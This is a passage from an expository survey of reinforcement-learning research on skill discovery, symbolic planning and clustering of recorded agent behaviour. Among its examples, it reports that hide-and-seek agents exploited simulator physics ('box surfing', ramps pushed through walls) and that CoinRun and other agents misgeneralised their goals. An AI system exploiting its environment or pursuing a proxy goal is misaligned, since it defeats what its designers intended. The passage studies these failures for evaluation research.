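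Finding the best division of a large graph is too slow, so Evans and Şimşek use an approximation called the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every state in its own cluster and moves states between neighbouring clusters as long as this raises modularity. It then treats each cluster as a single node and repeats the process, which produces a hierarchy of larger and larger regions. For each pair of neighbouring clusters, the researchers define a skill that can start anywhere in one and ends when the agent reaches the other. Higher-level skills use those from the level below.

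In a grid world with several rooms, the third level of the hierarchy had one cluster for each room. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the three top-level clusters matched the three poles that could hold the largest disc. In Taxi, a driver collects a passenger and takes them to a destination. For a given destination, the top level had three clusters in which the passenger was waiting, each at a different place, and a fourth in which the passenger was in the taxi or had arrived. Skills led from each waiting cluster to the fourth, but none led back. Someone who saw only these skills could infer that picking up the passenger is irreversible.

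That inference from a missing skill is sound because Evans and Şimşek generated the skills from the complete graph. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has only the part it has explored. When the researchers let an agent explore the rooms at random and build the graph as it went, the hierarchy had two levels after 30 states, three after 60, and five once the agent had observed every possible transition. Before then, a missing skill could mean only that the agent hadn't yet tried the relevant passage.

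### From skills to symbols

A full graph of the flat needs a separate node for every combination of positions, but planning a route through the locked door requires far fewer distinctions. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) prove that an agent's skills determine which distinctions it needs. They imagine a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock, first in a small grid, then in a large one, and then as a physical machine with cameras and motors. With suitable skills, the robot can plan in all three cases using the same four yes-or-no facts: whether it is near the key, is beside the lock, and holds the key, and whether the lock is open.

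Each fact is a symbol, which here means a name for a set of states together with a test for whether the present state belongs to that set. To see why skills determine the symbols, suppose that a robot starts somewhere in a set of states $Z$ and plans to use skill 1 and then skill 2. The plan is certain to be executable exactly when

$$Z \subseteq \mathcal{I}_1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z_1 \subseteq \mathcal{I}_2,$$

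where $\mathcal{I}_1$ and $\mathcal{I}_2$ are the skills' initiation sets and $Z_1$ contains every state in which skill 1 might end. Each further skill adds one more condition of the same form. Symbols for where skills can start and where they can end are therefore sufficient to check any plan. They are also necessary, because any other correct check would have to draw the same distinctions.

For the locked door, the skills look like this:

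| Skill | Can start when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the key | Always | The robot is near the key |
| Pick up the key | The robot is near the key | The robot holds the key |
| Go to the lock | Always | The robot is beside the lock |
| Open the lock | The robot is beside the lock and holds the key | The lock is open |

Suppose the robot starts without the key and plans to go to the lock and open it. The plan fails because the first step leaves the robot beside the lock with an empty gripper, and that state is outside the initiation set of "open the lock". If the robot first goes to the key and picks it up, each step ends in a state where the next can start. Anyone reading the table would learn that the lock needs a key, but nothing about the crate, because none of the four skills moves it or depends on where it is.

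If the robot learned to push the crate into the doorway, it would need a new symbol for whether the doorway was clear. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, Konidaris (2015) says more generally that new skills require a new representation, and proposes alternating between learning skills and building symbols. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) connects the symbol-building procedure to a robot system that discovers its own skills. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) works in the opposite order, learning symbols from demonstrations and then using them to learn skills.

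The 2018 procedure also shows which parts of an environment change separately. It puts two measurements into the same group, called a factor, if exactly the same skills change them. In a computer game with ladders, doors and treasure, it found seven factors: the player's horizontal position and vertical position, the angle of each of two handles, the key's position, the state of a bolt, and the gold coin's position. The key's horizontal and vertical positions formed one factor because the same skills changed both. A new skill that slid the key sideways would split them, so the factors show only what the agent's current skills can change separately, which may be less than the game allows.

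Some of the rules learned in the game were wrong. The only open place near the top of the game world had a ladder leading down, so the player could descend in every example from that height. The learning algorithm therefore produced rules under which being high up was enough to descend, even from places filled with concrete. Konidaris and colleagues point out that experience would soon correct such a rule if the agent could reach those places.

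The researchers also tested the procedure on a real two-armed robot in a room with a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a light switch. From 167 uses of skills they had supplied, the robot learned that it had to stand in front of the cupboard to open it, with its arms in a position that meant it was not holding the bottle. It also wrongly learned that driving from the cooler to the cupboard flipped the light switch about 4 per cent of the time, because the compressed sensor data from one run were distorted. An effect that appears in an agent's records may therefore not be real if the recording was faulty.

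*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) describes an agent whose knowledge consists of readable rules from the start. One rule is that if an item is on the agent's right and the agent turns right, the item will be in front of it. The rule's probability is the share of recorded cases in which the prediction came true. If the agent has never turned right with an item on its right, the probability is undefined instead of zero, which distinguishes an untried action from one that failed.

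In the test environment, the agent had to collect items in a fixed order, but it could sense only nearby items and whether it had just picked something up. Walking onto a type 3 item often did nothing, because the agent first needed one of type 2. The algorithm therefore added a new condition, "has type 2", to its rules. A person could learn the required order from the improved rules without seeing the environment's code.

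### Controlling one thing at a time

DIAYN gives an agent no reason to change only one thing per skill. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car in which changing the skill code alters the speed, steering and headlights all at once. Their method, DUSDi, splits the code into parts $Z^1, \dots, Z^N$ and assigns each part to one factor of the state. It maximises

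$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ I(S^i; Z^i) - \lambda\, I(S^{\neg i}; Z^i) \right],$$

where $S^i$ is the factor assigned to part $i$ and $S^{\neg i}$ is the rest of the state. The first term rewards control over the assigned factor and the second penalizes side effects. Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 because some side effects are unavoidable. The robot can't carry the key across the room without moving itself, and a heavy penalty might teach it to leave the key alone.

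Disentanglement is a score from 0 to 1 for how far each part of the code affects only one factor. DUSDi scored 0.86 in a simple shooting game, 0.71 in an environment with ten agents and ten stations, and 0.83 with a simulated household robot. A version of DIAYN with the same divided codes scored below 0.02 in all three.

If one part of the code moves the crate while the key and door stay put, the crate can move separately from them. Such a skill is more useful to an observer than one that changes all three together. If the key and the crate always move together, the cause could be a string between them or a badly trained policy. DUSDi also needs the list of factors in advance, so when Hu and colleagues gave it images, they first trained another network to separate the objects. DUSDi is therefore better at testing a proposed division of the environment than at finding one.

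### When diverse skills recover the true state

An agent with a camera receives images rather than a list of positions. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, asked when such an agent could work out the underlying state by learning diverse skills. They studied CSF, whose reward has the same form as METRA's, $(\varphi(o') - \varphi(o))^\top z$, but uses consecutive observations $o$ and $o'$ instead of states. They call the network that computes $\varphi$ the encoder.

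Their result is an identifiability theorem, which gives conditions under which only one answer is possible, apart from some stated ambiguity. The conditions are:

- The skills are directions of length one, and there are enough of them to span every dimension of the state.
- Each step changes the true state $s$ by a fixed distance, and the direction of change clusters symmetrically around the skill's direction.
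- Over all skills together, changes in every direction are equally common.
- An ideal observer could tell which skill was active from any single change of state.
- Different states always produce different observations, and small changes of state produce small changes of observation.
- The network compares state changes with skills through the product in the reward formula, is flexible enough, and reaches the best possible solution in training.

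If all of these hold, then $\varphi(o) = \mathbf{A}s$ for some fixed matrix $\mathbf{A}$. The encoder recovers the true state up to a linear transformation, which can stretch, rotate or mix the state's coordinates. If a robot's state is its distance east, $x$, and its distance north, $y$, the encoder might output $x + y$ and $x - y$. These two numbers contain all the information in $x$ and $y$, but a person wouldn't choose either as a coordinate.

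The conditions are demanding. If changes in every direction are equally common, every change must be as common as its reverse, which is false of a lock that opens and never closes. Two different states can also produce the same image if the key is inside a closed drawer. The evidence for the conditions about directions is indirect, because it comes from the features that CSF learned rather than the true states.

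In experiments with simulated bodies, Reizinger and colleagues measured how well a linear function of the learned features could reproduce the true state. The match was strong for the half-cheetah, the ant and a four-legged robot when the agent received measurements of its state. When the agent received camera images of the four-legged robot instead, the features still matched well, but the changes between consecutive features matched only moderately.

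In another experiment with the ant, the researchers fixed the set of skills at the start of training instead of drawing new ones throughout. When the set was too small, the ant explored less of its state space and its features matched the true state less well. This fits the theory, whose first condition requires at least 30 different skills because the ant's state consists of 29 numbers.

Features can also be useful without representing the environment accurately. When the ant's encoder had fewer dimensions than the state, it could no longer represent the whole state linearly, but the skills still did well on new tasks. Good task performance is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents its surroundings accurately. The researchers could check the features directly because the simulator supplied the true state, but nobody has the true state of an unfamiliar building.

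### Surfing on boxes

Learned behaviour can expose rules that an environment's designers did not intend. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned reward when they were all out of sight, and the seekers earned it when they could see a hider. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away.

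The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, a move the researchers called box surfing. This worked because an agent in this simulator moved by applying a force to its own body, even when it wasn't touching the floor, and could hold on to the box it was standing on. In other runs, hiders pushed ramps through the outer walls and out of the game, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle.

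These agents were competing for reward rather than practising skill discovery, but their behaviour revealed just as much about the simulator. It revealed much less about real boxes, so if a simulated version of the flat's robot surfed across the room on the crate, the owner should suspect the simulation before worrying about the robot. Box surfing also appeared only after hundreds of millions of rounds, so a list of the agents' skills compiled earlier would not have shown that the simulator's physics allowed it.

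### What a missing skill means

Suppose that a robot's repertoire for the flat contains no way of getting into the second room without the key. The lock may be secure, but there are other possible explanations. The robot's gripper might be too thick to slip the latch, in which case a robot with a thinner one could get in. The robot might have no sensor that registers the latch, so an objective based on what the robot senses would not reward moving it. The objective might also favour other behaviour, as it did when it left braking out of the repertoire in the slippery hallway. Or training might have stopped too soon.

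An investigator can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could repeat the search with a thinner gripper, then a sensor on the latch, then a different training objective. In a simulator, they could also start the robot with its gripper touching the latch, so it doesn't have to find the latch by chance. If the robot opens the door in any of these searches, it originally lacked the skill because of its design or training. If every search fails, the lock is more likely to be sound, although a robot with a different body might still open it.

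The simulator's code can sometimes show whether the robot needs the key to unlock the door. If the only instruction that unlocks the door first checks for the key, the robot will never learn to unlock it without one, however long it trains. It might still reach the second room with the door locked, for example by forcing itself through a wall, as the hiders did with their ramps.

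## How a trained agent's behaviour is sorted into clusters, and how stable the clusters are

An investigator without the simulator's code or the means to retrain an agent may have only recordings of what it did. Clustering can turn thousands of recordings into a list of behaviours short enough to read. The list depends on several choices the investigator makes, and some behaviours drop off it when those choices change.

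### From recordings to named groups

Most clustering methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. Record runs of the agent with its weights fixed.
2. Cut each run into pieces, or keep it whole.
3. Turn each piece into a list of numbers.
4. Measure the distances between the pieces.
5. Group the pieces that lie close together.
6. Watch examples from each group and give the group a name.

The choice of recordings limits what the clusters can show. In the study by He and colleagues, the clusters came only from runs that began in states where a rival agent did better, so they leave out whatever the tested agent did when it played well. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, had the agent take a random action at 5 per cent of steps. This adds variety to the recordings, but it also means they include moves that the agent would not have chosen.

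Rajapakse and colleagues cut their runs into overlapping pieces of 20 steps, so a behaviour that lasts 100 steps can appear only as fragments. In *IXDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) kept whole runs of Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They described each run by six averages, including how strongly the agent preferred some actions to others and how much future reward it expected. Averages discard the order of events, so a run in which the agent starts out confident and ends up hesitant can get the same numbers as one in which it does the opposite.

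Rajapakse and colleagues grouped the pieces with k-means, which assigns each piece to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its pieces, and repeats. To see what each cluster contained, they watched the pieces closest to its centre. These are the most typical examples, so this method could easily miss an unusual piece at the edge of a cluster.

### Four runs along a corridor

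Runs differ in length and speed, which makes them awkward to compare. Suppose a robot starts 3 metres from a door, and a recorder logs how far it has driven after each second.

| Run | Distance driven (metres) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Reached the door |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | Waited a second, then reached the door |
| C | 0, 1, 2, 2 | Stopped a metre short |
| D | 0, 1, 0 | Turned back |

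If we compare A and B second by second, they differ by a metre at three of the first four readings, although the robot did nearly the same thing in both. Dynamic time warping, the method that He and colleagues used, avoids this by letting one reading pair with several consecutive readings in the other run. The pairs must keep the order of both runs, and the first and last readings must pair with each other. The distance is the smallest total gap that any such pairing gives:

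$$D(i,j) = |x_i - y_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\},$$

where $D(i,j)$ is the smallest total for the first $i$ readings of one run and the first $j$ of the other.

The distance between A and B is zero, because A's opening 0 pairs with both of B's zeros. The distance from A to C is 1, because A's final 3 has to pair with a 2. The distance from A to D is 4, because A's 2 pairs with D's 1 and A's 3 pairs with D's final 0. B is also 1 from C and 4 from D, and C and D are 3 apart.

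Hierarchical clustering starts with each run in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Sequeira and Gervasio used complete linkage, which defines the distance between two clusters as the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other. Under this rule, A and B merge at distance 0, C joins them at 1, and D joins at 4.

The investigator then chooses where to stop merging, a cut that He and colleagues set as a fraction of the largest merging distance, which is 4 in the corridor. With a fraction of 0.10 or 0.20, the cut falls at 0.4 or 0.8 and leaves three clusters. With 0.30 it falls at 1.2, so C joins A and B, and the resulting list ("drove to the door", "turned back") hides a failure. A strange fifth run could have the same effect if it raised the largest distance to 12, because even the 0.10 cut would then fall at 1.2.

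Many researchers choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score. For each run, let $a$ be its average distance to the other runs in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the runs in the nearest other cluster. The run's score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

or 0 if it has a cluster to itself, and the clustering's score is the average over all runs. In the corridor, the three clusters score 0.50 and the two clusters score 0.60. The silhouette score therefore favours putting the robot that stopped short with the ones that arrived. It measures how well the distances separate the groups, and these distances take no account of what matters at the door.

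### Clusters from inside the network

*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* replaces the recorded positions with numbers that the policy network computes. The agent drives an underpowered car up a hill. The researchers started it from 100 combinations of position and speed, and at every step recorded the outputs of the 64 units in the network's second-to-last layer. The network computes its action directly from these outputs, so moments with similar outputs should lead to similar actions.

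The researchers compressed the 64 numbers to 13 with PaCMAP, a method designed to preserve both the fine detail and the overall shape of the data. A second algorithm, TRACLUS, cut each run wherever its path through this space changed sharply, then grouped segments that lay in dense bundles.

The same policy gave 42 clusters with the compression and 17 without it. The researchers preferred the 42 because some of the 17 mixed different behaviours. One contained both accelerating to the right while rolling right and accelerating to the left while rolling left. But they chose PaCMAP's most important setting by looking for the plot that separated the data most clearly, so that choice may explain some of the final clusters' clarity.

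TRACLUS labels a segment as noise if it has too few neighbours and lies near no dense bundle. Many segments got this label, and the researchers assigned each of them to the closest cluster. This describes the car's behaviour more tidily, but it would be a bad way to look for rare accidents. If a robot wedged a crate in a doorway once in 200 runs, TRACLUS would probably label that segment as noise, and the reassignment might put it in the same cluster as ordinary trips to the door.

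Rishav and colleagues reduce behaviour to a small set of codes before clustering it. Their network summarises the recent states and actions at each moment, then replaces the summary with the nearest entry in a learned list. The list had 16 codes for their grid world, and 128 for a simulated running robot and for the submarine game Seaquest. Each code becomes a node in a graph. The link between two codes should be strong if one often follows the other or if the codes are similar. (The printed formula adds a multiple of the squared distance between the codes, which, taken literally, would strengthen links between unlike codes.)

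Spectral clustering divides this graph where the links are weak. It uses the Laplacian matrix, $L = D - S$, where $S$ contains the link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each node's total link strength. Suppose four codes form two pairs, with a link of 1 inside each pair and links of 0.05 between codes in different pairs. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The largest gap is between the second and third eigenvalues, so the method produces two clusters.

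Rishav and colleagues adjusted the balance between the two kinds of link until people could interpret the clusters. This makes sense if the aim is to explain an agent to its users, but it means the clusters' readability is not evidence that the agent's behaviour naturally divides into them. Even after the adjustment, five of the 12 clusters in the grid world had names that mentioned exploration, and two were called "Transition stage". The researchers acknowledge that some clusters were hard to interpret.

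### Sorting runs by the policy behind them

Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to work out which policy produced each run in a mixed set of recordings. They point out that runs from different policies can pass through similar states, so distances between states can be misleading.

One of their methods, PG-Kmeans, first assigns the runs to clusters at random. It then trains an imitator for each cluster, a network that learns to predict the actions in that cluster's runs. Each run moves to the cluster $j$ whose imitator gives the run's actions the highest probability,

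$$\arg\max_j \sum_t \log \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and the cycle repeats until no run moves. With ideal training, every round that moves a run improves the total fit, and there are only finitely many ways to assign the runs, so the process has to stop. In the experiments it always stopped within 20 rounds, though it could stop at a poor answer.

Hu, Wang and Du knew the true source of every run, so they could score the clusters by normalised mutual information, or NMI:

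$$\mathrm{NMI}(C,L) = \frac{2\,I(C,L)}{H(C)+H(L)}.$$

Here $C$ is the cluster, $L$ is the true policy, $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information. The score is 1 when the clusters match the policies exactly, whatever the clusters are called, and 0 when the clusters give no information about the policies.

Suppose a key lies to a robot's left or right, and the robot drives left or right. There are eight runs, two for each combination of key position and driving direction. A policy that always drives left produced four of them, and a policy that always drives right produced the other four.

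| How an algorithm sorts the eight runs | NMI |
|---|---|
| Driving left; driving right | 1.00 |
| The same, but with the left-driving runs split into two pairs | 0.80 |
| The same, but with one right-driving run in the left-driving cluster | 0.56 |
| Driving towards the key; driving away from it | 0.00 |

In the third row, $I(C,L)$ is 0.55 bits, $H(C)$ is 0.95 and $H(L)$ is 1, so the NMI is 1.10 / 1.95, or about 0.56. Misplacing one run out of eight is enough to lower the score this far.

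The last row scores zero because each cluster contains two left-driving runs and two right-driving ones. But "drive to the key" and "drive away from the key" are also policies, and together they could have produced all eight runs. Nothing in the recordings shows which pair of policies did. Hu, Wang and Du use an equivalent example with two states and two actions, and they found the same ambiguity in practice. In one of their games, four numbered balls changed places among four fixed positions, and each expert policy always fetched the ball with its own number. The algorithm almost always grouped the runs by the ball's position. It grouped them by the ball's number only when it started from clusters that were already close to the right answer, with an NMI above 0.6.

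The methods worked well when the policies often chose different actions in the same state. PG-Kmeans scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on recordings of four simulated bodies, where each set mixed runs from a mediocre policy and an expert one. It scored only 0.12 on a path-following task in which the policies chose different actions only near the start. A single imitator could fit nearly all of those runs, so separating them would have done little to improve the fit.

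That result also suggests a limit on what the clusters can show when every recording comes from one agent. If the agent takes a skill code as input, the clusters might match its codes. If it takes no code and always does the same thing in the same state, one imitator could in principle fit every run, and any further division would reflect how the imitators were trained.

### Hierarchies from observations alone

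Some recordings, such as videos of people playing games, don't include the player's actions. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiSD, a method that finds skills in such recordings and combines them into larger ones. HiSD first assigns each frame to one of at most $K$ skills by its appearance. A penalty for giving different skills to frames that are close in time keeps the labels from switching rapidly back and forth.

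The second stage treats the labels as letters and looks for repeated sequences, using a compression algorithm called Sequitur. Suppose the letters for a robot are $k$ for fetching the key, $d$ for going to the door, $o$ for opening it and $c$ for pushing the crate, and that two runs read

$$k\,d\,o \quad\text{and}\quad c\,k\,d\,o.$$

The pair $k\,d$ occurs twice, so Sequitur replaces it with a new symbol, $A$. Now $A\,o$ occurs twice, so it becomes $B$. $A$ then appears only inside $B$, and Sequitur removes symbols used only once, which leaves $B = k\,d\,o$. The runs become $B$ and $c\,B$, and $B$ is a larger skill that a person might call "get through the door". HiSD puts a marker between runs so that no skill can span two runs.

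Harvey and colleagues tested HiSD on Craftax and on the full version of Minecraft, where they recorded 500 episodes of an agent collecting two blocks of stone. HiSD did best overall of the methods they compared, even though the two main alternatives were also given the players' actions and the correct order of the subtasks.

The user still has to choose $K$. For Minecraft, the researchers prepared one set of reference labels with 44 skills and another that merged those skills into 14 categories, so there was no single correct $K$. Working from observations also makes it harder to tell what the agent caused. For example, a video of a door swinging open looks much the same whether the robot or a draught pushed it.

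### Measuring a behaviour without clusters

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, do without clusters altogether. They define a behaviour as a measure on policies, meaning any function

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

that takes a policy from the set of all policies, $\Pi$, and returns a number. A higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. They want such a measure to capture actions that the agent tends to choose, across many episodes and to varying degrees, in a limited range of situations.

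Their measure of tailgating, for example, is

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}}\left[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}$ is a fixed collection of observations in which the agent's car is close behind another. If there are three such observations, and the policy slows down with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its tailgating score is $(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4$. The owner of a robot could similarly collect situations in which the robot has a crate beside a doorway, and average the probability that it pushes the crate in.

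Once the observations are fixed, the same policy always gets the same score, so two versions of an agent can be compared directly. The calculation needs no new runs. If the measure is differentiable, it also shows which small changes to the network's weights would strengthen or weaken the behaviour. Rachum and colleagues built a measure of collisions from six driving situations in which turning or accelerating had led to a crash two steps later, and tracked it during an agent's training. They describe how three existing methods could be adapted to explain why such a score is high, but they did not implement the adaptations.

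Choosing the observations is the hard part. A policy that starts to overtake 10 metres behind another car may score low on a measure built from situations at 20 metres. The policy may never encounter some of the other observations, and its choices there could be arbitrary. Overtaking also takes several actions in sequence, so one probability can't capture it. Rachum and colleagues accept that many overlapping measures can describe the same behaviour, so their definition makes the analyst's choices explicit but doesn't remove them.

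Somebody also has to think of a behaviour before defining a measure for it. Clustering can suggest behaviours nobody had thought of, and researchers can then use measures to track the interesting ones across versions of the agent.

### How much the clusters change

The number of behaviours is often the least stable part of the result. He and colleagues applied three cut thresholds to the same sets of runs. The table also gives the average number of starting states their method found for each task, because the runs came from these states.

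| Task | Starting states | Patterns at 0.10 | Patterns at 0.20 | Patterns at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered car (MountainCar) | 3,752 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| One-legged hopper | 1,739 | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Two-legged walker (Walker2D) | 1,543 | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

The car's number of patterns, three or four, hardly changes with the threshold. He and colleagues attribute this to the task's few state variables and small set of actions. The hopper's count falls by a factor of 18 as the threshold loosens. At the strictest threshold, the walker has almost as many patterns as starting states, so hardly any two of its runs shared a cluster. Even at the loosest, each pattern has only about 3.5 runs on average. The hundreds of patterns seem to reflect mainly small differences between walks, so they shouldn't be counted as hundreds of distinct behaviours. The walker's count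 also varied between repetitions of the whole test, with a 95 per cent margin of error of plus or minus 116 patterns at the loosest threshold.

Sequeira and Gervasio faced a similar choice with 1,000 runs of Breakout. The silhouette score was best with 14 clusters, but they presented five, which they thought gave the best balance between the number of clusters and their sizes. Two of the five are very uniform. One contains 70 runs that all scored 359 points and lasted 740 steps, and the other contains 63 runs that all scored 37 points and lasted 166 steps. The agent probably made almost the same moves in every run within each of these clusters. Such clusters would appear under nearly any clustering method, but they are not much more informative than a single run from each.

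Adding data can also remove a behaviour from the list. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce an earlier study that traced an agent's decisions to clusters of its training runs. In a small grid world with a goal and a lava square, they again found three patterns the earlier study reported: reaching the goal in the top right corner, travelling to the goal from the middle of the grid, and falling into the lava. They counted a cluster as showing a pattern if more than 90 per cent of its runs did.

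With 60 runs, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that all the runs in a cluster had the same length. This result appeared under two clustering algorithms but disappeared with 250 runs. They suggest it disappeared because the number of clusters stayed the same, so each had to hold more runs. With ten clusters, for instance, the average size would rise from six runs to 25, and six runs are much more likely than 25 to share a length by chance. The three original patterns remained both with the larger sample and when the algorithm was changed.

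Outside the grid world, the results were much weaker. In Seaquest, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could clearly identify only one of the three reported behaviours, refilling the submarine's oxygen. They found no recognisable behaviours in the clusters for a simulated running robot or for the games Breakout and Q\*bert. These failures are hard to interpret because the team had no original code for Seaquest or the running robot and had to guess many of the settings. Still, they show that little of such a result may carry over when another team rebuilds the method from a published description.

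The clusters also depend on the algorithm's random starting point. On recordings of the hopper, only a quarter of single runs of PG-Kmeans reached an NMI of 0.99 or more, and the average was 0.26. Hu, Wang and Du therefore ran the algorithm several times and kept the result that best fit the recorded actions, which doesn't require knowing the true policies. This raised the share of results with an NMI of at least 0.99 to 80 per cent. Their other method, which represents each recorded run as a point and pulls the points towards learned centres, depended more on the number of clusters. On the hopper data, its NMI fell from 0.66 with four clusters to 0.46 with eight.

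Rajapakse and colleagues report that their method is sensitive to how they encode and cluster the pieces. When they plotted the clusters for a four-legged robot, one contained at least two separate clumps of points, which they had grouped together based on the silhouette score. They note that large clusters could contain less frequent behaviours that the method has not separated.

### Useful without being unique

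Clusters can be useful without being the only correct way to sort an agent's behaviour. Someone arranging furniture might sort a robot's runs by route, while someone worried about accidents might sort the same runs by how they ended. The two sets of clusters could have an NMI near zero and both be accurate. The clusters for the underpowered car helped the researchers find a region where the policy chose badly between driving straight up the hill and backing up for more speed. They could improve the policy's choices there whether or not 42 was the right number of clusters.

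Some claims about an agent's behaviour, such as "some runs end in the lava", don't depend on where the cluster boundaries fall. But the claim that the agent has 14 behaviours, or that some behaviour is missing from the list, is true only relative to a particular encoding, distance measure and threshold. Even a cluster that appears under every method describes only observed behaviour.

The easiest check is to repeat the clustering with different random seeds and compare the results by NMI. However, a high score can be uninformative. If two clusterings each give every run its own cluster, their NMI is 1 whatever the runs contain, and the walker's 1,506 patterns are close to one per run. Different seeds can also produce the same wrong clustering, as they did when the algorithm kept sorting runs by the position of the ball.

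Changing the encoding is a harder test of the clusters' stability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the network that turned grid-world runs into numbers with two others, one of which was BERT, a language model trained on text. The clusters still showed similar high-level behaviours. Patterns created by one encoder would be unlikely to reappear with two such different ones, so this is fairly good evidence that the patterns are in the runs themselves.

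Clusters are most convincing when they predict something that wasn't used to form them. Sequeira and Gervasio didn't use the score or the number of lives left, but their clusters differed greatly in both. Two clusters contained runs from early in the game, with between three and four lives left on average, but one averaged 12 points and the other 318. This check isn't fully independent, because one of the six averages used for clustering was the agent's own estimate of its future reward, which should be related to the score.

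Rajapakse and colleagues tested their clusters by retraining. Their agent controlled a half-cheetah and had to balance speed against saving energy. They trained a smaller policy on all the recorded pieces, then trained others, leaving out a different cluster each time. With equal weight on both goals, leaving out a cluster of short, slow hops raised the speed score from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered the energy score from 2,129 to 1,813. Leaving out a cluster of long strides had the opposite effect. Both results fit what the researchers saw in the videos. But when speed counted three times as much as energy, leaving out any one of the six clusters changed each score by less than 5 per cent. The encoder had also received the rewards as part of its input. Leaving out random sets of pieces as large as the clusters would help show how much of the change comes from training on less data.

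An investigator with 200 runs of a robot could also cluster the first 100 and assign each of the others to the nearest cluster. They would then cluster the second 100 separately and check whether the two groupings of those runs agree. This would have been a good way to catch the clusters of equal-length runs. It is a poor test for rare behaviour, because an event that happened only once can't appear in both halves. The investigator should list such runs separately and watch each one.

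## When a behaviour cluster is evidence of a capability

Suppose that an observer sorts a robot's runs into clusters, and one cluster survives every change of random seed and encoding. The observer watches some of its runs, names it "fetches the key", and reports that the robot can fetch a key. A stable cluster is not enough to justify that report, or to justify treating the list of clusters as a list of capabilities. The observer also has to assume that:

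1. The name correctly states what the behaviour is directed at. A robot that drives to the key may only be driving to the corner where the key always lies.
2. The behaviour would recur under other conditions, such as a new layout or an unfamiliar opponent.
3. A behaviour with no cluster is one that the agent lacks. The observer needs this assumption only to treat the list as complete.
4. The same behaviour comes from the same internal process. Otherwise, two runs that look alike may be poor guides to each other once the conditions change.

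### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was the only reward and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably, so someone clustering these runs could reasonably name the main cluster "gets the coin".

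The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new conditions the agent keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal other than the rewarded one.

A success rate can easily suggest a capability that the agent may lack. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the whole difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view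 behind the agent.

An agent that isn't trying to reach the coin might be heading for the wall beside it or just moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "moves right" describes its behaviour better than "goes to the wall".

Agents made similar mistakes in other games. A simulated mouse trained to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had learned the colour rather than the shape.

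In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Someone watching the training runs might have named the cluster "collects keys to open chests" and been wrong about why the agent collected them.

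In each case, the agent's behaviour in the training levels could not distinguish the intended goal from a simpler one. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" call for the same behaviour if the coin is always at that end, so more recordings from those levels would not show which goal the agent had learned.

Varied training can prevent the mistake, but the amount of variation an agent needs differs between tasks. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. The mouse, however, kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region of the maze. A cluster of successful runs does not show whether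 training was varied enough.

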